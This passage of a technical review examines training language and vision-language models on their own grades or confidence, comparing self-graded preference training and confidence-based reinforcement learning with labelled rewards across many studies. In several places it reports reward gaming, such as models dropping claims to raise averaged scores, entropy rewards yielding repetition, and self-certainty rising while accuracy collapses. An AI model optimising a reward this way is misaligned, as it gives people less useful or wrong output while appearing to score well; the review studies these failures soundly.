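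This substantial gain shows that a model's judgments can contain information that its usual confidence leaves out. But ECE can fall this much without the model getting any better at finding its errors. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and its confidence is always 0.95. Lowering every confidence to 0.70 reduces ECE by 71%, from 0.35 to 0.10, but the model still can't use its confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones, because every answer has the same confidence.

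SECL also works only if the judgments are better calibrated than the confidence they replace. This isn't guaranteed, since Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was poorly calibrated until they put labeled examples in the prompt. The theoretical support is also limited. SECL's paper cites Kalai and colleagues for the gap between judging and writing, but their bound concerns randomly chosen falsehoods, not the ones a model tends to write. If a model tends to repeat a myth, it will probably also judge the myth true, and training will raise its confidence in the myth. Only a test with external labels can show whether this has happened, and SECL's reported success rests on such a test.

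The paper predicts that the gap will widen in larger models but does not test this. It also suggests using the same approach to improve factual accuracy. The model's judgments would then affect which claims it makes as well as its confidence in them, so a wrong judgment could add false claims to its answers.

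## Preference training on the model's own grades

SECL uses a model's judgments to correct its confidence. Other experiments have used such judgments to change what a model writes, by building preference pairs from self-grades instead of external labels. The grades can be badly calibrated for this purpose, as long as they rank the responses correctly.

An early study, *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), trained the same models on pairs of responses ranked by agreement with Wikipedia and on pairs ranked by a model's own confidence, and compared the results. The models were the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-1 and Llama-2, which are small and old by current standards.

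### Two graders for the same responses

The training prompts asked for biographies of 296 people and for answers to six questions about each of 150 medical conditions, such as the common symptoms of a stroke. There were ten versions of each biography and six of each medical answer. GPT-3.5 split every version into claims. One grader was FActScore, with Wikipedia as its evidence. The other used no reference text and worked as follows:

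1. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question that doesn't give away the answer. The claim that Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello becomes a question about which instrument he plays.
2. Llama-1 answers the question 20 times.
3. A program groups the answers that use the same words. The share of answers in the largest group is the confidence for that claim.
4. The average over all claims is the score of the response.

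Any two responses to the same prompt then form a pair, with the higher-scoring one preferred. Ten biographies of one person make 45 pairs, so each task provided a little over 13,000 pairs, minus ties. DPO on these pairs gave the following shares of correct claims for new people and conditions:

| Model and task | Fine-tuned start | Self-graded | Wikipedia-graded | Share of the labelled gain recovered |
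|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, biographies | 0.701 | 0.846 | 0.895 | 75% |
| Llama-2, medical | 0.635 | 0.704 | 0.783 | 47% |
| Llama-1, biographies | 0.568 | 0.783 | 0.812 | 88% |
| Llama-1, medical | 0.630 | 0.642 | 0.707 | 16% |

The last column divides the gain from self-grades by the gain from Wikipedia grades. Self-grades did well on biographies but much less well on medical questions. Tian and colleagues saw the same difference with the chat version of Llama-2, where self-grades achieved about 77% of the gain from Wikipedia grades on biographies and 20% on medical questions. One likely reason is that questions about symptoms or treatments have several right answers, as the question about Katherine Ryan's profession did.

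The models also differed in how much they wrote, which the shares don't show. On biographies, training with either grader cut Llama-2's false claims from 5.2 to about 2 per response. But the Wikipedia-graded model's correct claims rose from 12.2 to 17.1, while the self-graded model's fell to 11.3. After training on its own grades, Llama-1 made almost 50% fewer claims in biographies, and about 25% fewer correct ones. On medical questions, it made more correct claims, but its false claims also rose, from 6.3 to 6.9 per answer.

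The way the confidence is computed may explain some of this. It is the share of answers in the largest group, whether or not that group agrees with the claim. Suppose one biography says that Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951 and another gives the correct year, 1955. Both claims lead to the same question, so if 18 of the 20 answers are 1955, both get a confidence of 0.9. The grade therefore measures how consistently Llama-1 answers the question, and two biographies that cover the same facts get the same score even if one has them all wrong. Preferred and rejected biographies differ in which facts they cover. A model trained on such pairs can learn to avoid subjects on which Llama-1 answers inconsistently, but it doesn't learn from them to prefer 1955 to 1951.

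In an ablation, GPT-3.5 replaced the crude word matching that decided which answers had the same meaning, and the share of correct claims in biographies fell from 0.840 to 0.794. Tian and colleagues suspect that word matching always errs in the same direction, while GPT-3.5 errs in both. A constant error doesn't change the order of the responses, so the preference pairs stay the same.

The recovered shares are uncertain for two reasons. The confidence scores always came from Llama-1, even when Llama-2 was being trained, so only the Llama-1 rows show a model learning from its own grades. FActScore was also used both to choose the training pairs for the Wikipedia-graded model and to test the result, which could inflate the labelled gain. When people checked Llama-1's responses against Wikipedia, they found a gain of 0.264 on biographies, close to the 0.252 measured by FActScore. On medical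 questions, they found a gain of 0.176, while FActScore measured 0.272. Shrinking the labelled gain by that proportion would raise Llama-1's recovered share from 16% to about 24%, which is still low. Nobody checked the self-graded responses by hand.

### Training the grader first

If poor grades hold this method back, better grades should help. *Self-Alignment for Factuality* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2024) replaced the 20 answers with P(True), which does depend on the claim itself. Llama-2's P(True) was overconfident and sometimes close to guessing. Its AUROC was 0.513 on TruthfulQA and 0.528 on medical exam questions, but 0.798 on CommonsenseQA.

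They therefore trained the grader before using it. The model answered about 50,000 questions based on Wikipedia and 32,500 from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, several times each. A separate entailment model compared each answer with the answer key. The grader then learned to give the right verdict, "True" or "False", with the loss

−log σ(log π(right verdict) − log π(wrong verdict))

where π is the probability the model gives to a verdict. Written out, this is

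−log [π(right verdict) / (π(right verdict) + π(wrong verdict))]

which is the usual cross-entropy loss for a choice between two options. It therefore favors calibrated verdicts, and the trained grader was indeed less overconfident. Its AUROC rose by 4 to 8 points on all five tests, to 0.590 on TruthfulQA and 0.604 on the medical questions.

The next table gives the FActScore for biographies and the accuracy on TruthfulQA multiple-choice questions after DPO on the pairs that the two graders chose. The second row comes from Zhang and colleagues' own rerun of the method that samples 20 answers.

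| Source of the grades | Llama-1: biographies / TruthfulQA | Llama-2: biographies / TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 30.7% / 25.6% | 40.5% / 28.9% |
| Sampled answers | 30.9% / – | 42.7% / – |
| P(True), untrained | 31.3% / 36.6% | 42.7% / 43.2% |
| P(True), trained on answer keys | 38.3% / 45.5% | 46.5% / 44.1% |

On biographies, the untrained grader produced only 8% of the trained grader's gain for Llama-1 and 37% for Llama-2. Sampled answers did no better, whereas the original study found large gains. Zhang and colleagues suggest this could be because they used far fewer training prompts.

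The TruthfulQA results look more favorable to untrained self-grades, but they are hard to interpret. Llama-2's untrained grader chose the right option on only 32.6% of questions when tested on its own, yet the model trained on its grades reached 43.2%. Some of that gain probably came from something other than the grades, such as practice with this kind of question.

The paper describes the method as "solely relying on the model's internal knowledge". This is true when the grader judges a biography, but the grader learned to judge partly from answer keys for about 82,000 questions. None of these labels concerned the test biographies, so the method shows that a grader can learn from one set of labels and then grade a different kind of text. As in the earlier study, GPT-3.5 extracted the claims and wrote the questions, but it didn't judge whether the claims were true.

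Training on the better grades raised the share of Llama-2's claims that were true, but it also raised the number of false ones. Correct claims rose from 8.8 to 12.1 per biography, and false claims from 12.7 to 14.4.

### Collecting the labels in advance

Checking claims against retrieved pages is slow when every training response needs a reward. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, do this checking before training. Their method, KLCF, samples eight responses to each training prompt from the base model, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, checks every claim in them against Wikipedia. For the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, it checked almost 700,000 claims from about 13,000 prompts.

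The results serve two purposes. The most important supported claims become a checklist for each prompt, with 11 items on average. Supported and refuted claims also train a copy of the base model to score a claim's truth without looking anything up. GRPO then uses the reward

¼ × recall + ¼ × precision + ½ × truth score

plus smaller terms for style, format and length. Recall is the share of checklist items that the response gets right. Precision is the share it gets right among the items it mentions. The truth score is the average over all claims in the response.

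Wikipedia determined every item on the checklist and every label that the truth scorer learned from, although Li, Wang and colleagues call the reward free of external knowledge. They acknowledge this dependence when they discuss the risk that a model's mistaken beliefs could reinforce themselves, since their safeguard is the Wikipedia training. Training does run without retrieval, and computing the rewards took 127 seconds per step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore.

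On a balanced test of supported and refuted claims, the untrained 14B model classified 64.5% correctly. A few examples in the prompt raised this to 81.0%, and training on the labels added only another 2.5 points. So a model can judge many of its claims from memory once it understands the task. The test left out claims that Wikipedia had too little information to support or refute, and these are probably harder to judge.

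Li, Wang and colleagues also tried the untrained P(True) method from *Self-Alignment for Factuality*. In the table, precision is the share of claims that a search of the evidence supported. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by 64 for LongFact and by 32 for LongWiki, capped at 1. LongWiki is a set of prompts based on Wikipedia articles.

| Training of Qwen2.5-14B | Biographies: FActScore | LongFact: precision / recall | LongWiki: precision / recall |
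|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 46.8% | 0.685 / 0.614 | 0.435 / 0.661 |
| Own P(True), untrained | 52.0% | 0.718 / 0.232 | 0.567 / 0.498 |
| FActScore as the reward | 54.8% | 0.690 / 0.634 | 0.473 / 0.532 |
| KLCF, truth score only | 69.6% | 0.793 / 0.633 | 0.724 / 0.369 |
| KLCF, all three parts | 61.2% | 0.704 / 0.776 | 0.552 / 0.681 |

The self-graded model became more precise, and on LongFact it was more precise than full KLCF, but it did this by including far fewer claims in its answers. A recall of 0.614 corresponds to about 39 supported claims per answer, and 0.232 to about 15. GPT-4.1, which judged both accuracy and completeness, chose the self-graded model's LongFact answers over the base model's in only 8.6% of comparisons.

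Averaging grades over claims rewards a model for leaving out its less certain claims, whoever does the grading. Suppose an answer has ten claims with a calibrated grade of 0.9 and ten with a calibrated grade of 0.6. The average is 0.75, and about 15 of the claims are true. Deleting the second ten raises the average to 0.9 but leaves only about 9 true claims. KLCF's truth score had the same effect on LongWiki when used alone, even though it was trained on labels. Averaging doesn't always have this effect. Tian and colleagues also trained models on an average, using grades based on Wikipedia, and the models made more correct claims in all four cases.

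KLCF's checklist counteracts the problem by listing true claims the model could make and rewarding it for including them. A self-grade of the finished text can't do this because it doesn't cover claims the text leaves out. In principle, a model could write its own checklist from claims that recur across its samples, but it would then be rewarded for repeating its consistent errors.

The truth scorer stays fixed during training, so nothing corrects it if answers drift toward claims it overrates, as in the example of dates and places. The gains on new prompts suggest any such drift was limited here. But Qwen2.5-72B both labelled the training claims and judged the test answers, so the earlier reservation applies to these gains too.

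### Self-grades that overlook the image

A vision-language model has an additional weakness as its own grader, because the word associations that lead it to mention a kettle that isn't in a kitchen photo also raise its grade for that sentence. *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (Zhou, Fan and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a score for how well each sentence fits the image.

Their method, CSR, has the model LLaVA-1.5 write a description one sentence at a time and try several candidates for each. A candidate's self-grade is the product of its token probabilities. Its image score comes from CLIP, a separate model that learned to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns the image and the sentence into vectors, and the score is 100 times the cosine of the angle between them, or 0 if that is negative. The reward is a weighted sum:

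reward = λ × image score + (1 − λ) × sentence probability

The model generates further sentences from the candidates with the highest and lowest rewards. The completed descriptions with the highest and lowest total rewards form a pair for DPO. The trained model then generates new pairs, and the process runs for three rounds in all.

CLIP provides the outside evidence here. No annotator has to label the descriptions, but CLIP itself was trained on captions from other people. Zhou and colleagues also prove, in a simplified linear model, that giving the image score some weight improves the result. The proof assumes that the model relies too little on the image, so it explains why the correction could work but doesn't show that real models need it.

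They tested each score alone and both together. The figures are averages over the study's benchmarks, on a scale where 100 is best:

| Scores used to choose the pairs | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 66.6 | 68.1 |
| Sentence probability only | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| Image score only | 67.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | 72.4 | 72.0 |

The self-grade alone provided about a third of the full gain for the smaller model and almost none of it for the larger one. Combining it with the image score worked better than expected from the two separate gains. This is odd given the formula, because a sentence probability lies between 0 and 1, while the image score can go up to 100. With equal weights, a difference of more than one point in the image score would outweigh any difference in probability, and the pairs would be nearly the same as with the image score alone. The training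 probably rescaled the scores or gave the image score a very small weight.

The self-grade looks better on invented objects. One version of CHAIR measures the share of captions that mention at least one object that isn't in the image. For the 7B model, this share fell from 48.8% to 24.0% with an existing text-only self-rewarding method and to 21.0% with CSR. For the 13B model, it fell from 48.3% to 37.0% and 28.0%, respectively. The two methods differ in more than the image score, so this comparison doesn't isolate CLIP's contribution. CHAIR doesn't penalize a caption for leaving things out. On a test of open-ended answers about images, self-rewarding lowered the 7B model's score from 63.4 to 61.2, while CSR raised it to 71.1.

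### Asking about objects the model invented

A sentence's probability measures how readily a model writes it, but the model might rely more on the image when asked a question about the sentence. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* before building their training method, OSCAR. LLaVA-1.5-7B captioned 500 photographs, and 49.0% of the captions mentioned at least one object that wasn't there. The researchers then asked the same model whether each invented object was in the image. Removing the objects for which it answered no lowered the share of captions with invented objects to 36.0%.

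The invented share of all object mentions fell from 14.3% to 9.3%, which means that the model rejected only about 39% of the objects it had invented. On POPE, where the objects come from the test, the same model scored 86% on F1, which balances missed objects against false alarms. Models seem to be much worse at rejecting objects they invented themselves, which is consistent with the theoretical bound on judging errors.

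Also, human annotators had already marked the invented objects, so the model never had to judge the real ones. A model that answered "No" to everything would have cut the share of faulty captions to zero. The test measures how many errors a self-grader could catch, but not how many true claims it would remove.

In training, OSCAR's self-grade for a whole sentence is the probability that the model answers "No" when asked whether the sentence mentions objects that aren't in the image. A tree search tries different sentences, completes the caption after each one, and passes the result back to the earlier sentences. This can identify a sentence that contains no invented objects itself but tends to lead to one later.

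A second reward applies to the completed caption. If the caption mentions any object that is missing from MSCOCO's human annotations, the reward is 0. Otherwise the model rates the caption's logic, fluency and redundancy from 0 to 10. DPO then trains on the best and worst captions from the search and on pairs of better and worse sentences. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B after one round:

| Reward | Captions with an invented object | Invented share of object mentions |
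|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Self-grade, no search | 46.7% | 13.8% |
| Self-grade, with search | 45.6% | 13.5% |
| Reward gated by annotations, with search | 44.0% | 12.6% |
| Both rewards, with search | 32.0% | 9.7% |

The self-grade with search lowered the share of faulty captions by 3.4 points, and the annotation-gated reward lowered it by 5.0. Together they lowered it by 17.0, possibly because the annotations reliably show whether a whole caption is faulty and the self-grade helps locate the faulty sentence. If the test used about 500 captions, each percentage has a standard error of about 2 points, so the differences between the three partial versions are too small to mean much. The full method's result differs from theirs by far more than the standard error.

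Chen and colleagues also compare OSCAR with a self-rewarding baseline that uses the same hallucination reward and a simpler search. This baseline reached 38.4%, which fits poorly with the table. Judging by its description, its result should have been close to the table's 46.7% or 45.6% for the self-grade. It may have trained for more rounds. Depending on which figure is right, the self-grade alone achieves between a fifth and three fifths of what OSCAR achieves in one round.

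Further rounds lowered the share of faulty captions to 27.6% for the 7B model. For the 13B model, it fell from 44.8% to 5.4%. The same kind of annotation was used to help choose the pairs and to score the captions, which could favor OSCAR. On AMBER, a separate benchmark, the share of responses with a hallucination also fell, from 31.2% to 17.2% for the 7B model and from 30.3% to 8.0% for the 13B model. The share of objects in the image that the models mentioned fell slightly, from 49.6% to 45.7% for the 7B model and from 50.9% to 47.6% for the 13B model, so shorter lists of objects explain only a small part of the improvement.

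OSCAR makes a better case for training a model on its own text than on its own grades. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10,000 captions from the stronger Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA's hallucination rate on AMBER doubled to 62.7%. They explain that the weaker model learned to mention details it couldn't see. Fine-tuning LLaVA on its own unselected captions left the rate almost unchanged at 30.6%, and fine-tuning on the captions that OSCAR preferred lowered it to 15.4%. A model may therefore learn best from text it wrote itself, with labels from another source.

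### Pairs that need no judge

If self-grades are unreliable and human labels are expensive, another option is to create errors on purpose. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) take captions from the web and change a detail, such as the color of a fence. They pair each original, as the preferred caption, with its altered copy, as the rejected one, and use the pairs to train a small linear scorer that reads the internal states of Qwen3-VL, whose weights stay frozen. They don't need anyone to compare responses, but they still use a labelled benchmark to choose which layer the scorer reads.

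The results, from October 2026, show that a model's internal states can hold information that its probabilities don't reflect. On VL-RewardBench, a set of response pairs with human preferences, Qwen3-VL gave the better response a higher likelihood in 53% to 57% of cases, where guessing gives 50%. The trained scorers were right in 67% to 72% of cases, and the largest beat GPT-4o, which was right in 66%.

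Likelihood did badly partly because it depends on wording. When the researchers edited captions in ways that kept them true, the original had the higher likelihood 91% of the time. The scorer based on the 2B model rated the original higher 51% of the time, which is close to chance.

Yet the scorers were little help in finding the most truthful of a model's own captions. Li, Fan and colleagues sampled 16 captions per image and let a scorer choose one. The chosen captions contained invented objects about as often as the model's default captions, which it writes by picking the most likely token at each step. A perfect choice would have lowered the rate to between 6% and 9%. The scorers did better at a different task, ranking a caption above a copy with one planted error, which they did at least 93% of the time. But the planted error changed the score only slightly compared with the ordinary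 variation between captions, and each of the 16 captions contained its own mistakes.

Training the scorer on the model's real mistakes helped. The researchers used programs to label the model's own outputs, checking captions against object annotations and answers against answer keys, then retrained the scorer on 3,462 pairs. The captions it chose had a hallucination rate 5.1 points lower than that of the default captions (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.1). On VL-RewardBench, however, the same scorer's result fell to 61.5%. A good score on other models' responses is therefore weak evidence that a grader can judge the outputs of the model being trained. The researchers used CHAIR both to label the captions and to measure the improvement, so the result shows only a reduction in invented objects.

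The researchers then used DPO to train the 2B model on three sets of preference pairs drawn from its own outputs. A scorer trained on altered captions chose the first set, and the labelling programs chose the second. In the third set, a control, each pair was two random responses with one arbitrarily marked as preferred.

| Pairs used for DPO | Captions with an invented object | Invented share of object mentions | Words per caption |
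|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 44.6% | 8.3% | 245 |
| Chosen by the scorer | 39.0% | 7.9% | 228 |
| Labelled by programs | 41.4% | 7.3% | 242 |
| Random | 41.2% | 8.2% | 245 |

Training on the pairs chosen by the scorer lowered the share of faulty captions by 5.6 points, but training on random pairs, which contain no information about truth, lowered it by 3.4. The scorer's captions were also 7% shorter, which leaves less room to mention something that isn't there. Li, Fan and colleagues conclude that the choice of pairs had no demonstrated effect on the trained model. The training was light, so stronger training might produce a difference between the three sets.

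In OSCAR's ablation, the self-grade lowered the share of faulty captions by 2.3 points without search and 3.4 points with it. Random pairs lowered it by at least as much here, though with a different model. Neither CSR nor OSCAR includes random pairs in its main comparisons, so it is unclear how much of their smaller gains came from the grades.

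## Reinforcement learning on the model's own confidence

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for its confidence in each new answer it samples, so every update changes both the answers and the grades that later answers will get. When a model trains on preference pairs, by contrast, its grades stay fixed. Nearly all of the work on reinforcement learning from confidence uses math problems. Researchers withhold the answer keys during training and use them afterwards to check whether the model became more accurate or just more confident.

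Certainty rewards use the token probabilities within a single answer. Let p(v) be the probability of token v at one position, V the number of tokens in the vocabulary and T the number of tokens in the answer. Two common certainty rewards are

self-certainty = −(1/(T × V)) × Σ log(V × p(v))

negative entropy = (1/T) × Σ p(v) log p(v)

where both sums run over all positions and all tokens. Self-certainty is the average KL divergence between a uniform distribution and the model's own.

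Both rewards usually rise as the probabilities become more concentrated, but they can disagree. Suppose there are four possible tokens. If one has a probability of 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17 and the self-certainty is 2.08. If two have 0.499 each and the other two have 0.001 each, the entropy rises to 0.71, which indicates less confidence, but the self-certainty also rises, to 2.42. Self-certainty depends heavily on how close to zero the probabilities of unlikely tokens are, so it can be high even when two tokens are equally likely.

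Agreement rewards compare several sampled answers to the same question. In majority voting, each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common final answer and 0 otherwise, which reduces sampling consistency to a binary score.

### One problem, eight answers

In GRPO, an answer's advantage is the distance of its reward above or below the group's average, in standard deviations. Suppose a model answers a problem eight times, giving 18 four times, the right answer, 24, three times, and 30 once. With invented entropies, the advantages are:

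| Sampled answer | Average entropy | Advantage from negative entropy | Advantage from voting | Advantage from the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1 | +1.66 | −1.00 | −0.77 |
| 18 | 0.2 | +1.11 | +1.00 | −0.77 |
| 24 (right) | 0.3 | +0.55 | −1.00 | +1.29 |
| 18 | 0.4 | 0 | +1.00 | −0.77 |
| 24 (right) | 0.4 | 0 | −1.00 | +1.29 |
| 18 | 0.6 | −1.11 | +1.00 | −0.77 |
| 18 | 0.6 | −1.11 | +1.00 | −0.77 |
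| 24 (right) | 0.6 | −1.11 | −1.00 | +1.29 |

Voting reinforces every copy of the wrong answer and penalizes every correct one. The entropy reward reinforces the single answer of 30 the most, because the model generated it with the lowest entropy. It also reinforces one correct answer and penalizes another.

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding the Journey, Not Just the Destination*, try to keep wrong answers from winning the majority vote by giving more weight to answers with steadier confidence. The weight is exp(−s), where s is the standard deviation of the gap between the two highest token probabilities over the whole answer. This gap lies between 0 and 1, so s is at most 0.5 and the weights lie between about 0.61 and 1. The weighting could therefore reverse the four-to-three vote for 18 over 24, but never a vote of five to three.

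### The early gains

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, trained six models with negative entropy as the only reward, a method they call RENT. The models were tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Except on GSM8K, they trained on the same questions that later tested them, but without the answers. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of math problems and on GPQA, a set of hard science questions:

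| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 90.6% | 76.2% | 42.3% | 11.0% | 31.1% |
| Correct format only | 91.3% | 77.4% | 45.8% | 15.6% | 33.8% |
| Random, 0 or 1 | 91.0% | 77.4% | 45.9% | 15.6% | 34.2% |
| Negative entropy | 91.1% | 82.3% | 51.8% | 27.0% | 36.5% |

RENT raised accuracy by an average of 7.5 points across the five sets, and random rewards raised it by 2.6. About a third of the gain therefore required no information about confidence. On GSM8K, the only set with separate training questions, RENT beat the format reward by more than one point for just one of the six models, Mistral-7B. Four of the others already got more than 85% of these questions right, so they had little room to improve.

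Confidence in the last part of a response tracked accuracy much better than confidence in the first part, but confidence in the tokens of the final answer tracked it poorly. Prabhudesai and colleagues warn that overconfidence could make the method "fail catastrophically", and they don't expect it to match training on true answers.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, made that comparison for self-certainty. Their method, Intuitor, is GRPO with self-certainty in place of the usual reward. They trained base models on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with seven sampled answers to each. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B, including two tests of programming skill that none of these versions trained for:

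| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Answer keys | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

On the two math sets, rewarding self-certainty produced about three quarters of the gain from rewarding matches with answer keys, and voting produced nearly all of it. Self-certainty did best on programming. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but it had mostly produced repetitive text before training, so much of that gain came from learning to write a coherent answer.

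Zhao and colleagues also tested other models. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) calculate in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that, across six models, Intuitor achieved between 76% and 111% of the gain from answer keys on the two math sets.

### Rise and fall

The results change with longer training. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied both kinds of reward in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains a model on answers that a program can check, and the unsupervised version uses no answer keys.

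Their theory treats all these rewards as ways to sharpen the model's original distribution. With voting and a KL penalty of strength β = 1, the sharpening formula would raise the share of samples that answer 18 in the example from 50% to 73%, 88% and 95% over three rounds. A real update achieves only part of this increase. He et al. prove that the model still ends up giving only the majority answer, as long as that answer stays the same throughout training. The proof uses the latest model as the reference in each round, so the penalty never pulls the model back to its starting point.

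He et al. tested how often training with a certainty reward corrects a wrong answer by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems. The model's default answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in the answer it already favored.

In training on about 17,000 problems, rewards based on voting at first matched or beat rewards based on answer keys, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. He and colleagues tried five rewards and varied four training settings, and nearly every run eventually deteriorated. With the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

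The runs failed in different ways. Rewarding the product of the token probabilities led to very short answers, because each additional token lowers the product. Rewarding low entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict and so lowers the average entropy. The runs that used self-certainty or voting as the reward deteriorated more slowly.

Training remained stable for 600 steps with 128 problems or fewer, but collapsed with 512 or more. In one run with 32 problems, nearly all the majority votes were wrong, yet the model improved on other problems. He et al. explain that training on so few problems changes the model only locally. The stability may also have a simpler cause. Once all the samples for a problem agree, they earn the same reward, so their advantages are 0 and the problem has no further effect.

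He and colleagues also found that the time to collapse predicts how much a model would gain from training on true answers. They define collapse as the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse generally gained more from training on true answers, and measuring the time to collapse used less than a fifth as many tokens as that training. Because they define reward accuracy by comparison with the true rewards, the measurement needs an answer key, although they say it requires no true answers. Without the key, someone watching the run would see only a rising reward.

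The same difficulty affects stopping a run early. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Intuitor's self-certainty rose while accuracy on held-out math problems fell to zero for Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The study therefore reports Intuitor's results from the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy, and identifying that checkpoint requires labels.

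Lu and colleagues suspect that averaging self-certainty hides uncertain parts of an answer. When they rewarded only the most certain tenth of the tokens, accuracy rose quickly and then fell sharply. Rewarding the least certain tenth preserved more of the gain. Their own method, SIF, sorts each answer's tokens by self-certainty and compares answers at several points in that ranking. By default, an answer earns a reward only if it beats at least three quarters of the others. The table shows average accuracy on 12 math and science tests:

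| Model | No training | Intuitor, best checkpoint | SIF, last checkpoint | Answer keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

Training with SIF worked better than training with answer keys on both Qwen models, without checkpoint selection. But Wilson and colleagues point out that Qwen models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so the smaller gain on Llama may be more representative.

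### Buying a few true labels

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same rise and fall in Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters trained by majority vote. The share of correct votes declined before accuracy dropped sharply. In another run, the researchers used the answer key to exclude every problem with a wrong majority vote, and training became stable. This is good evidence that the wrong votes caused the collapse.

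Correcting some wrong votes helps more than correcting others. Wang and colleagues measure the value of a label by the distance between the advantages from voting and those from the true answer:

gap = √(Σ (true advantage − voting advantage)²)

For the eight answers above, the gap is 5.3, close to the maximum of 5.7. If all eight were wrong, the true advantages would all be 0 and the gap would be 2.8. Getting a label therefore helps most when the model sometimes finds the right answer but usually gives a wrong one.

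Computing the gap requires the true answer, so the method, CARE, predicts the gap instead. One small classifier estimates whether the majority vote is right, using the model's internal states, the lengths of the answers and how the votes split. CARE keeps the majority votes rated most reliable, at reduced weight. For the remaining problems, a second classifier estimates how many of the minority answers are correct, and from that, the gap. CARE obtains labels for the problems with the largest predicted gaps and drops the rest. Each new label also helps train the classifiers.

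The researchers trained on the same set of about 17,000 problems and bought labels for 20% of them, or roughly 3,400 in each of two passes. The table shows average accuracy on six math tests:

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Votes, with 20% true labels at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| CARE, 20% true labels | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
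| All true labels | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

CARE achieved 85% to 95% of the gain from full labeling. With 40% of the labels, it matched full labeling on the 1.7B model, the only size for which the study reports this test. Labels for randomly chosen problems did not help overall, because the wrong votes on the other problems remained. Training on those labels alone worked better than combining them with votes.

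Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *DE-Venus*, using Qwen3-8B on a different set of problems. The model averaged 42.7% on math tests with voting and no labels, 46.7% with full labeling, and 47.9% with a method that used labels for 10% of the problems. That method keeps a vote only if the model's internal states resemble those from answers already checked against the key.

### How wrong votes can cancel out

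Given these results, it is surprising that voting works when many votes are wrong. Wilson and colleagues attribute its success to batching, since each update adds up the changes computed from many problems and applies the total to the same network. In batches of 64 or more, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. The combined update made correct answers more likely on 82% of the 76 problems whose majority answer was wrong.

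Wrong votes mostly cancel if they push the model in unrelated directions. A hundred such pushes of size 1 add up to a push of about size 10, while a hundred in the same direction add up to 100. Correct votes share a direction, so they dominate as the batch grows.

To make this precise, Wilson and colleagues compare the update from voting with the update from true answers. They call the sideways part of the voting update, relative to the size of the true update, its misdirection. In a very large batch,

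misdirection ≈ w × (size of errors / size of true updates) × √(a / b)

where w is the share of problems with a wrong vote, a is the average alignment between the errors on different problems, and b is the average alignment between the true updates. The sizes are typical values for a single problem. If the errors have no common direction, a is 0 and the misdirection disappears, however many votes are wrong.

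They tested this with several rewards on the same answers from Qwen3-1.7B. The last column estimates the cosine similarity between the average update under each reward and the average update under true answers, corrected for sampling noise. A value of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, though noise can push an estimate slightly above 1.

| Reward | Wrong rewards | Agreement with the true direction |
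|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True labels, flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True labels, flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True labels, flipped according to length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Self-certainty, as in Intuitor | – | 0.902 |

Flipping labels at random did not harm the direction, but flipping the same share of labels by a common rule nearly destroyed it. For majority voting, the agreement was close to 1 on all five models tested. Self-certainty scores confident writing higher on every problem, so its errors are related.

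The initial direction doesn't determine the final accuracy, though. On Qwen2.5-7B, the agreement for self-certainty was only 0.536, yet Zhao and colleagues found that Intuitor improved the same model slightly more than training with answer keys did.

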